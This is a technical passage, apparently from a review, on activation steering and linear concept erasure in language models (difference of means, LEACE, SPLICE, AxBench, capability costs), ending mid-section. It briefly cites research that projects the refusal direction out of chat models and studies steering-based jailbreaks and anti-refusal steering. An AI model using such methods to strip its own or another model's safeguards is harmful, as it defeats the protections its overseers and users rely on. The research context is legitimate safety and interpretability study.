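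The training data may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones. The instructions for the two sets of responses also came from different mixes of text, code and mathematics. The difference of means therefore includes differences in writing style and subject matter. These confounds may partly explain why the filter of Xenos and colleagues improved the difference of means so much on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much of the vector came from these confounds.

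### Better training and better features

Training a vector on the model's output gave both the best and the worst steering vectors on AxBench. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* attributes some of the failures to the steering strength used in training. A vector trained only at a strength of 1 may work badly, and the experimenter must still search for a suitable strength afterwards.

The paper's solution is to train the direction and the strength together. Their product determines what is added to the model, so if one is trained faster, the other must be trained proportionally slower to keep the product from changing too abruptly. With suitable settings, the method needs no separate search for each vector. On AxBench, vectors trained this way and added only at a few prompt tokens outperformed vectors added throughout the prompt and response.

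*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also reports a gain from optimisation. It used AxBench's scoring to compare methods on six levels of a scheme for classifying educational tasks, such as remembering and evaluating. At the "understand" level, Contrastive Activation Addition scored 0.752, optimising the steering without sparse features scored 0.907, and optimising sparse features scored 0.950. The sparse version scored highest on five of the six levels, though every method scored poorly on "remember", which required suppressing the model's tendency to elaborate.

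*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests a shift adapter, a trained method that adds learned shifts to the activations, on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.072 for the difference. The low score of the difference of means in Wu and colleagues' tests may therefore be due more to how they found the vector, and where they added it, than to addition itself. LoRA scored about 0.64 on the same model in those tests, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

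Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench also underestimated sparse autoencoders. They looked for features that matched the tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag well if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They discarded features with little apparent influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. These features steered nearly as well as the LoRA baseline, but worse than prompting.

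Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call this a partial rebuttal. In AxBench, methods must find a vector for a given concept, whereas their procedure starts with thousands of features and keeps the ones that clearly match a tag. Their result shows that some autoencoder features steer well. But someone with a particular concept in mind may not find a good feature for it, while a difference of means needs only examples of the concept.

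### How small a change has an effect?

Researchers can also compare directions by measuring how far they must push an activation along each one before the rest of the model responds. Preliminary experiments from 2026 did this with Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The experimenters built contrast directions from 30 matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. For ten new prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at an early layer towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much the activation at the second-to-last layer changed.

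Small rotations had little effect in any direction. The English-to-Mandarin direction produced a large response after a much smaller rotation than the autoencoder directions did, and the autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The experimenters found the same pattern for the Python-to-Haskell and male-to-female directions. They also found it when they added the vectors without fixing the activation's length, and when they measured the change in the model's predicted next tokens. In Qwen, the Mandarin direction had its greatest effect at a rotation of about 20 degrees, where about 80% of output tokens were Mandarin.

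The random directions were differences between the activations of random web texts, which makes them a fairly demanding comparison. But switching languages changes nearly every word that follows, while an autoencoder feature may represent something much narrower. A narrow feature could have a small effect on later layers even if the model uses it. A fairer comparison would use directions for concepts that should change the text by similar amounts.

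### When does a difference of means work?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering increased the model's average preference for the wanted answer but reduced that preference on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

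Changing the prompts did not solve this. The experimenters tried seven ways of producing the contrast, using combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. None was clearly best, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. Yet vectors built from the same questions could be very different, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors can produce the same behaviour.

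Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would be easier to steer. One is how closely the paired differences align, measured by the cosine between each difference and their average. A single vector can represent most of the differences if they point in roughly the same direction, but the average may suit few of the pairs if they are scattered.

The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the difference of means. Braun and colleagues measured this with d′, the gap between the centroids divided by the standard deviation within each set. The two sets formed separate clusters along this direction for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlapped for difficult ones. In the worked example, d′ is 1 along the difference of means and 1.67 along Fisher's direction.

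Vector length may explain part of this relationship, because most of the experiments used a multiplier of 1 without scaling the vectors to a common length. If every paired difference has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with the average, the steering vector has length 8. With a cosine of 0.3, its length is only 3. Behaviours whose paired differences agree more are therefore steered more strongly. This could account for some of the larger average effects, but it is less likely to explain why a smaller share of questions moved the wrong way.

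Braun (2025) adds, in a master's thesis on the same experiments titled *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that having too few examples was probably not the main problem. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs, as expected if their paired differences point in similar directions.

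The thesis also reports that the positive and negative activations for difficult behaviours separated completely along Fisher's direction, even where they overlapped along the difference of means. This is weak evidence that the model clearly represents those behaviours and that averaging fails to find them, because Braun fitted Fisher's direction to 1,000 activations and measured the separation on the same 1,000. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate that many points, whatever their labels. Testing the direction on new activations would show whether the separation generalises.

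*When is Your LLM Steerable?* follows individual attempts at steering. Its authors steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, for a total of 1.4 million responses. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, succeeded, or failed to answer the prompt coherently because the push was too strong. The success rates, averaged over all the strengths they tried, were:

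| Model | Difference of means | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The classifier did slightly better on two of the three models, which seems to conflict with AxBench. But these averages include steering strengths that were much too weak or too strong, and the experimenters tried 45 strengths for the difference of means and only 18 for the classifier. AxBench chose a strength for each concept before comparing the methods, so it better shows how well each can work when tuned. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer than styles of discourse, personas or topics.

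The experimenters also trained a predictor to recognise the outcome of steering from the first six tokens of a response. It compares the activations with and without steering at several layers. The direction in which steering moved the activations was the most useful for prediction, and the size of the movement mattered less. When steering used the difference of means, the predictor scored about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. It recognised excessive steering most reliably and often mistook successful steering for steering that was too weak.

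With such a predictor, the experimenters tried only the 20 most promising steering strengths for each prompt and concept. They achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

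## What is lost when a direction is projected out of the activations?

Projecting out a direction gives every activation the same value along it, which removes the differences between activations along that direction. Any feature that lies partly along the direction loses some of its signal, even if it is unrelated to the concept. Adding a vector preserves the differences between activations because it shifts them all by the same amount.

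### How much of each feature survives

Suppose that a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with f, the feature's direction scaled to length 1. One unit of the feature then gives a reading of 1. Projecting out a direction u, also of length 1, turns f into f − (f·u)u, so the reading becomes

f·f − (f·u)² = 1 − cos²

where cos is the cosine between f and u. The feature keeps 91% of its reading at a cosine of 0.3, 64% at 0.6 and 36% at 0.8.

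Projection also makes the reading of one feature depend on other features. Let g be the direction of a second feature, perpendicular to f. Before the projection, one unit of the first feature adds nothing to the reading of the second, but afterwards it adds −(f·u)(g·u). This is zero only if u is perpendicular to f or g.

In the love–hate example, the difference of means has 2 of love, −2 of hate and 1 of accidental fluency. Its length is 3, so u = (0, 2, −2, 0, 1)/3. After projecting out u, one unit of each feature gives these readings:

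| One unit of | Love reading | Hate reading | Fluency reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 5/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 |
| Hate | 4/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Fluency | −2/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 |

Fluency has a cosine of 1/3 with u, so projecting out u leaves 8/9 of its reading. Each unit of love now lowers the fluency reading by 2/9, so the later layers receive a lower fluency reading for a loving text than they did before. Emotional intensity is perpendicular to u, so its reading doesn't change.

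Before the projection, one unit of love raised the love reading 1 above the hate reading. Afterward, it raises the love reading only 1/9 above. If u had contained only equal and opposite amounts of love and hate, this difference would be zero. The accidental fluency in u therefore damages the model's fluency signal and leaves some of the concept behind.

Adding the unscaled vector, 3u, affects fluency in a different way:

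| Texts, average | Original fluency | Add 3u | Subtract 3u | Project out u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Hate | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |

Adding the direction raises fluency by 1 on every input and subtracting it lowers fluency by 1, so either way the love texts remain 1 unit more fluent than the hate texts. Projection removes that difference but barely changes the neutral texts. Which operation does more harm depends on whether a constant shift or a missing difference disrupts the later layers more.

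Most features should lose very little, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions the squared cosine between the removed direction u and a random direction averages 1/4,096. The loss is mainly in features that resemble the concept or that entered the vector as confounds. When an experimenter deletes several directions at once, the average loss to another concept depends on how much its directions overlap with the deleted ones. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found more overlap between sentiment and depression than between either and political leaning.

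### Zero is an arbitrary level

Another problem does not appear in the love–hate example, because its u is perpendicular to the large offset that all the activations share. The direction in the cheerful–gloomy example, (0.6, 0.8), is not perpendicular to the shared offset. The cheerful texts have projections of 7.2 and 10 along it, and the gloomy texts have projections of 3.4 and 3.8. Projecting out the direction sets all four to 0, which is below the lowest original projection of 3.4, so by this measure every text is now gloomier than the gloomiest example was.

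*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* traces the problem to an unstated assumption that the zero vector means the concept is absent. Typical activations are often far from zero, and models normally show most behaviours to some degree. For image models, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that setting a component to zero neutralises it only when the component is centred at zero.

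The remedy that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes, affine concept editing, replaces the component along u with that of a reference point r:

h' = h − (h·u)u + (r·u)u

If the reference is the midpoint between the centroids, (3.5, 5), both centroids move to that point, and every text's projection becomes 6.1, halfway between the averages for cheerful and gloomy text. If the reference is the gloomy centroid, both centroids move to (2, 3), and every text has the average level of gloom for gloomy text.

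The experimenter can then add αv, where v is the difference of means. If the gloomy centroid is the reference, α = 0 gives the average gloomy level and α = 1 the average cheerful level, however cheerful the original text was. Ordinary addition can't do this because its result depends on the activation's starting value.

Someone still has to choose the reference, and the midpoint may not be neutral either. French nouns are masculine or feminine, so if a model represents grammatical gender along one direction, the midpoint between the two may be a level that no ordinary noun has.

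The choice of reference made a large difference in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. Projecting a direction to zero made it write a jumble of numbers and word fragments, while the affine version produced coherent text. The experimenters inspected the activations and concluded that the plain projection was too strong an intervention in this model, though it had not been in Llama 2.

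### When can no linear predictor find the concept?

Even with a good reference, deleting one direction may leave the concept readable along others. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it can beat the best constant guess under any convex penalty for errors. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation.

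One half of the proof uses the same averaging step as Belrose's worst-case guarantee. Replacing every activation with the average for its class can't raise a linear predictor's average penalty. If all the classes have the same average, this replacement makes the predictor give the same output for every text, so some constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

The proof of the converse starts with the best constant guess, which gives every coordinate a weight of zero. If one class's average differs from the overall average, moving the weights slightly along that difference lowers the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The constant guess is therefore best only if all the class averages are equal.

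For a concept with two classes, this means the direction to delete is the difference of means. It is the only single direction that makes the centroids coincide when projected out. In the earlier example with text length, the centroids differ by (1, 0) and Fisher's discriminant is (1, −0.8). Projecting out Fisher's direction leaves the centroids (0.39, 0.49) apart, so a new classifier can still detect the concept.

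This problem recurs in iterative nullspace projection, an older method that trains a classifier, deletes the direction of its weights, trains another classifier on what remains, and so on. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one. An edit that makes the average activation the same for all 18 parts of speech deletes only 17 dimensions.

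### The smallest sufficient edit

Many edits equalise the class averages. Replacing every activation with zero does it, but destroys everything else. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the overall average from the activation.
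2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Find the component of the whitened activation that lies along the differences between the classes.
4. Undo the whitening of that component and subtract it from the original activation.

For two classes, these steps reduce to

h' = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ

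Here m is the overall average, δ is the difference of means, and w, Fisher's direction, is δ multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. LEACE moves activations along δ, as ordinary projection does, but uses w to calculate how far.

The covariance matters because other features can contribute to the component along δ. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four activations. The first coordinate can be read as text length, and the second as text length plus sentiment. Text length and sentiment are unrelated, and each is either 1 or −1.

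| Sentiment | Original | Ordinary projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Positive | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Negative | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The centroids differ only in the second coordinate. Ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero, which removes the text length it contains along with the sentiment. LEACE uses the first coordinate to calculate how much of the second is text length, and removes only the rest. Both edits hide sentiment completely here, but the average squared change is 2 for ordinary projection and 1 for LEACE. After LEACE, a later layer can still read text length from the second coordinate.

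Unlike an ordinary projection, LEACE can make activations longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an ordinary projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance. The blend still equalises the class averages because both methods do.

### What happens to language models after erasure

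In their first experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's final activations for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it identified women's and men's professions correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also widened this gap to 0.158. A linear classifier could therefore still treat women and men differently, although it couldn't predict gender from the same activations.

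In the second experiment, the researchers removed part-of-speech information at every layer of seven models. An edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so they fitted the edits in order, with the earlier edits already applied. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an ordinary projection to zero. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

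| Model | Unaltered | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
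| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions had almost no effect, as expected from the geometry, but deleting part-of-speech information made the models much worse at predicting text. Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline. Predicting nearly every word involves grammar, so these results are weak evidence of how much harm deleting a narrower concept, such as sentiment, would do. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

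They attribute SAL's higher error to greater damage to other features. But SAL ignores the correlations between features and projects to zero instead of to the average, so the comparison can't show how much damage each causes. LEACE also doesn't always beat a simpler edit. In preliminary tests, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that replacing the projection in affine editing with LEACE gave no better control over the model's behaviour and often made it worse.

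In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to remove gender stereotypes, such as plumbers being male, from Llama models without removing facts about gender, such as waitresses being female by definition. They gave the models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on each profession's stereotype score and factual score.

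The paper compares SAL and LEACE with its own method, SPLICE, which also equalises the averages but leaves the covariance between the activations and a second label, here the factual score, unchanged. It applies all three edits only to the last layer. Each cell gives two factors by which the odds of "he" are multiplied, first for a one-unit increase in the stereotype score, then for a one-unit increase in the factual score. A factor of 1 means no effect.

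| Model | Unaltered | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59; 15.71 | 0.80; 5.90 | 0.85; 12.14 | 0.79; 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84; 20.2 | 0.84; 4.81 | 0.88; 16.32 | 0.81; 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98; 19.02 | 0.87; 3.50 | 0.88; 7.68 | 0.82; 13.43 |

Every edit removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SAL also removed much of the factual effect. LEACE removed less of it, as expected, because it allows for correlations. Although SPLICE kept the covariance fixed, it made the factual effect much stronger in both Llama 2 models and weaker in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, where experimenters usually steer.

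The three methods delete the same direction and differ only in where they put the activations afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained after the edit would make the same predictions in all three cases, as long as the training didn't penalise large weights, because it could adjust its weights to whatever remained. But the rest of a language model isn't retrained after each edit, so its later layers process the edited activations with their old weights. The model therefore loses the information that the edit destroyed, along with some remaining information that its later layers can no longer use.

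### Features that correlate with the concept

Linear edits unavoidably do some damage. Suppose a linear predictor's output averages 1 for comedies and 0 for tragedies, whatever their mood. The two genres are equally common, and 80% of the comedies are cheerful while 80% of the tragedies are gloomy. The output then averages 0.8 on cheerful texts and 0.2 on gloomy ones, so it also partly predicts mood.

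After an edit that equalises the averages for cheerful and gloomy texts, no linear predictor can behave like this. One that still separates the genres by 1 within each mood has to offset its output by mood:

| Texts | Average output before | Average output after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful comedies | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gloomy comedies | 1 | 1.3 |
| Cheerful tragedies | 0 | −0.3 |
| Gloomy tragedies | 0 | 0.3 |

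The output now averages 0.5 for both moods, but the gap between cheerful comedies and gloomy tragedies, which together make up 80% of the texts, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Within each genre, the output now depends on mood, so anyone who knows a text's genre can predict its mood from the output.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this dilemma arises whenever a concept correlates with another label. An edit that hides the concept from linear predictors over all the data must either remove the linear signal for the label or leave the concept linearly readable among items with the same label. SPLICE keeps the signal for the label, so it leaves the concept readable among those items. The result may also explain why differences between women and men partly returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier.

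He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among faces that shared the other attribute. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each group. On chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary LEACE. However, when the erased attribute and the diagnosis are correlated, it lets a predictor guess the attribute from the diagnosis.

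### Non-linear traces

A non-linear predictor can still tell two groups of texts apart when their averages are equal. In the cheerful–gloomy example, the cheerful texts end up closer to the shared average than the gloomy ones, so a predictor that measures distance from that point can still classify all four texts correctly. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they might use this kind of remaining difference.

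*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives an edit that transforms the activations of one class to match the average and spread of the other, so that both classes vary by the same amounts in the same directions. This would remove the difference in distance, but subtler differences in shape could remain, and applying the edit requires knowing which class each text belongs to. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

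Singh and colleagues point out that even a perfect erasure of toxicity could lead a model to write more toxic text, because it might no longer be able to tell toxic text from harmless text. Moving activations towards the average for harmless text avoids this problem, because the model can still represent the difference.

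## Does steering with a contrast vector lower a model's capabilities?

Adding a vector to an activation destroys no information, but the later layers have fixed weights that were not trained on activations shifted in this way. The model may therefore perform worse on other tasks, and the size of any drop has to be measured.

### What the measures miss

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
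|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy, as on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects | Whether the model picks the right answer from a short list | Damage that appears only in longer text |
| Open question answering, as on TriviaQA | Whether the model can recall a fact without a list of options | Damage to reasoning |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts ordinary text | Errors that build up when the model continues from its own words |
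| Judged fluency | Whether the text reads well | Fluent text that is wrong or unhelpful |
| Pairwise win rate | Whether a judge prefers the steered response to the unsteered one | The reason for the preference |

Tests with short answers can miss much of the damage that steering does to a model's reasoning. Suppose steering adds a 1% risk of a mistake at every step. It would then cause errors in 1% of one-step answers but in about 18% of 20-step calculations. Scores can therefore fall on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve by writing out their working, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely change.

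Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing evenly among ten tokens. Experimenters usually measure the steered model's perplexity on human-written text, where it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Some increase in perplexity is expected, because a model steered away from toxicity should give toxic text a lower probability. Other experimenters measure the unsteered model's perplexity on text that the steered model wrote. Repetitive text can get a low perplexity on this test, since the tenth repetition of a phrase is easy to predict.

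A steered model's win rate can fall because the model lost ability or because steering had its intended effect. For example, a model steered towards compassion might console someone who only asked for a spreadsheet formula, and it would lose the comparison even if it could still produce the formula.

A test with few questions can also miss a small loss in capability. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes a test of Gemma-2-2B on the first five MMLU questions from each subject, 285 in all. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Comparing the steered and unsteered model on the same questions narrows that margin, but a loss of a point or two would still be hard to detect.

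### Which comparison tests the subtraction?

A lower score under steering may not be caused by the concept direction itself. One control is to steer with a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any push of that size does as much harm. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build a more closely matched control by splitting the training examples at random and subtracting one half's average activation from the other's. This vector comes from the same texts but has no consistent connection to the concept.

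Experimenters also need to test several steering strengths and compare methods at strengths that have the same effect on the concept. Otherwise, a method can appear to preserve capabilities only because it barely changes the concept.

None of these controls isolates the effect of the subtraction. To do that, a study would need to compare a contrast vector with the plain average of the same positive texts, at strengths that affect the concept equally. The small blind comparison of "Love" with "Love" minus "Hate" and Jorgensen and colleagues' test of centring made similar comparisons, but neither measured unrelated abilities.

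Neither Panickssery's team nor any of the four 2026 benchmark studies described below ran this comparison. Their results show how much capability a model loses when a contrast vector is added, but not whether it would lose more without the subtraction.

### Early results

Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ten MMLU questions from each subject, adding their vectors at layer 14 with multipliers of 1 and −1. They found no significant effect, and they write in their abstract that the method "minimally reduces capabilities". The test was lenient because they rewrote the questions to have only two options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 50%, and because they did not test the larger multipliers that had degraded the model's writing.

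Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, projected the refusal direction out of chat models. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly stayed close to the originals, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped more consistently.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), however, found that steering worsened answers to the complex questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In some cases the loss was equivalent to halving the computation used to train the model. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte and colleagues, 2024) found that steering raised perplexity on well-written conversations. Many papers on steering did not report such measurements.

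In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of capability when steering against character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. To get a vector for each trait, they used opposing system prompts to make a model show or avoid it, averaged the activations over each set of responses, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then fine-tuned models on data that instilled the traits. Subtracting a trait's vector from a fine-tuned model's activations as it ran suppressed the trait, but strong steering also lowered MMLU accuracy.

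Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better, limiting the trait while preserving more MMLU accuracy. While the vector supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. The finished model also runs with nothing added to its activations, so its later layers don't receive shifted inputs.

### "Virtually unchanged" scores

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, ran MMLU and TriviaQA as a check in a study of jailbreaks. They tested three contrast vectors at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5 in six models, and described performance as "virtually unchanged". That description doesn't fit their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 59.6% on MMLU without steering:

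| Behaviour | Change at −1.5 | Change at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | −3.6 points | −5.0 points |
| Opposing LGBTQ rights | −7.5 points | −7.3 points |
| Self-awareness | −8.5 points | −4.1 points |

The score fell in all six settings, by 6 points on average. TriviaQA accuracy also fell in all six, by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

The other models' stable scores are weaker evidence than they seem that steering preserves capabilities. Gemma 7B scored 22% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had almost no measurable capability to lose. Qwen2.5-7B improved by up to 12.3 points, but its unsteered score of 46.1% was about 20 points below that of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The unsteered 7B model may often have failed to answer in the required format, and steering may have reduced those failures.

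Each of the four Qwen models kept the same TriviaQA accuracy, to a tenth of a point, in every setting. This is surprising because the same vectors changed the models' MMLU scores. The vectors may not have affected how the models generated answers on TriviaQA.

Results from the two largest Qwen models offer some support for the claim that losses are small. Qwen2.5-14B lost at most 3.2 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-32B at most 1.6. But the unexplained TriviaQA scores make it hard to rely on these results alone.

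### Steering within a budget

Instead of choosing a strength and measuring the loss, an experimenter can set an acceptable loss and look for the strongest steering that stays within it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for Contrastive Activation Addition in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues:

1. Raj built a vector for each behaviour and chose the layer where it had the greatest effect on the behaviour.
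2. At that layer, Raj tested multipliers from −2 to 2 on MMLU, on science questions from ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.
3. Raj kept the most effective multiplier that met a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points. The lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy had to stay within the budget on all three benchmarks.
4. Raj then fixed the multiplier and repeated the tests on new questions.

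Raj tested 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. With a budget of 1 point, only 24 had a usable multiplier, and only 9 passed on new questions. With 3 points, 55 had a usable multiplier and 40 passed both the behaviour and capability tests. Raising the budget to 5 points increased the number that passed both to only 43.

Steering may have done little harm despite the poor result at 1 point. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The average loss is zero, but its 95% interval extends to about a 1-point loss. Raj acknowledges that these cautious limits may explain many of the failures.

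Raj also ran two tests on the vectors chosen with the 3-point budget that were not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so each was worth about 1.6 points. The loss was clear in 14 of the 56 cases, and the interval included zero in the other 42. Since every case used the same 64 questions, the average may partly depend on which questions Raj chose. Even so, the contrast with the protected benchmarks is what one would expect if small errors build up over a long calculation.

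A steered model may also fail to stop writing, which multiple-choice tests can't detect. Raj generated 288 sets of open-ended responses, each with negative, no and positive steering. In 12 sets, at least one response hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets were from Llama 3.1 8B, with steering against refusal or towards hallucination.

Raj compared the real vectors with random ones, including some scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviours, which is good evidence that steering works because of the vector's direction. But Raj didn't test the random vectors on GSM8K, so we can't tell whether the losses there came from the vector's direction or its size.

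### Effects and side effects together

Yang and colleagues measured the intended effect and the side effects of 23 methods at a range of strengths. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the 500 concepts from AxBench, and tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, fluency, bias and safety. Their main comparison averages eleven of these side effects with equal weight.

No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater average side effects. The prompts were short instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. Steering methods that train the intervention generally had a better balance between the intended effect and side effects than those that compute it from averages or other statistics. For most steering methods, side effects grew with the intended effect.

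The average combines changes in ability, safety and bias, so an improvement in one can offset a loss in another. The separate scores for Gemma-2-2B therefore show changes in ability more clearly. As in AxBench, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. The columns for other languages show averages across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Fluency lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
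|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR, a trained method whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Vector trained only to produce positive responses | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

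In English, steering with the difference of means lowered relevance by 0.84 points for each point of concept gained, compared with 0.12 for prompting. In other languages, it added as much of the concept, but its side effects more than doubled. A vector that seems to have fairly small side effects in the language of its training examples may have much larger ones in other languages.

The difference of means scored low in AxBench, where different models wrote the positive and negative texts. Yang and colleagues had the same model write both and used the same instruction for both texts in each pair. The difference of means still had a weak effect and greatly reduced capabilities, so the mismatch in the original data can't fully explain the low score. However, they used the same layer for all methods that steer at a single layer, and chose it to match earlier work on trained methods. They also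 chose one strength for all concepts, which disadvantages any method whose best strength varies between concepts.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. A vector's direction, as well as its size, can therefore affect these abilities.

### How an honesty vector cost 16 points

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested different ways of applying the same vector. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

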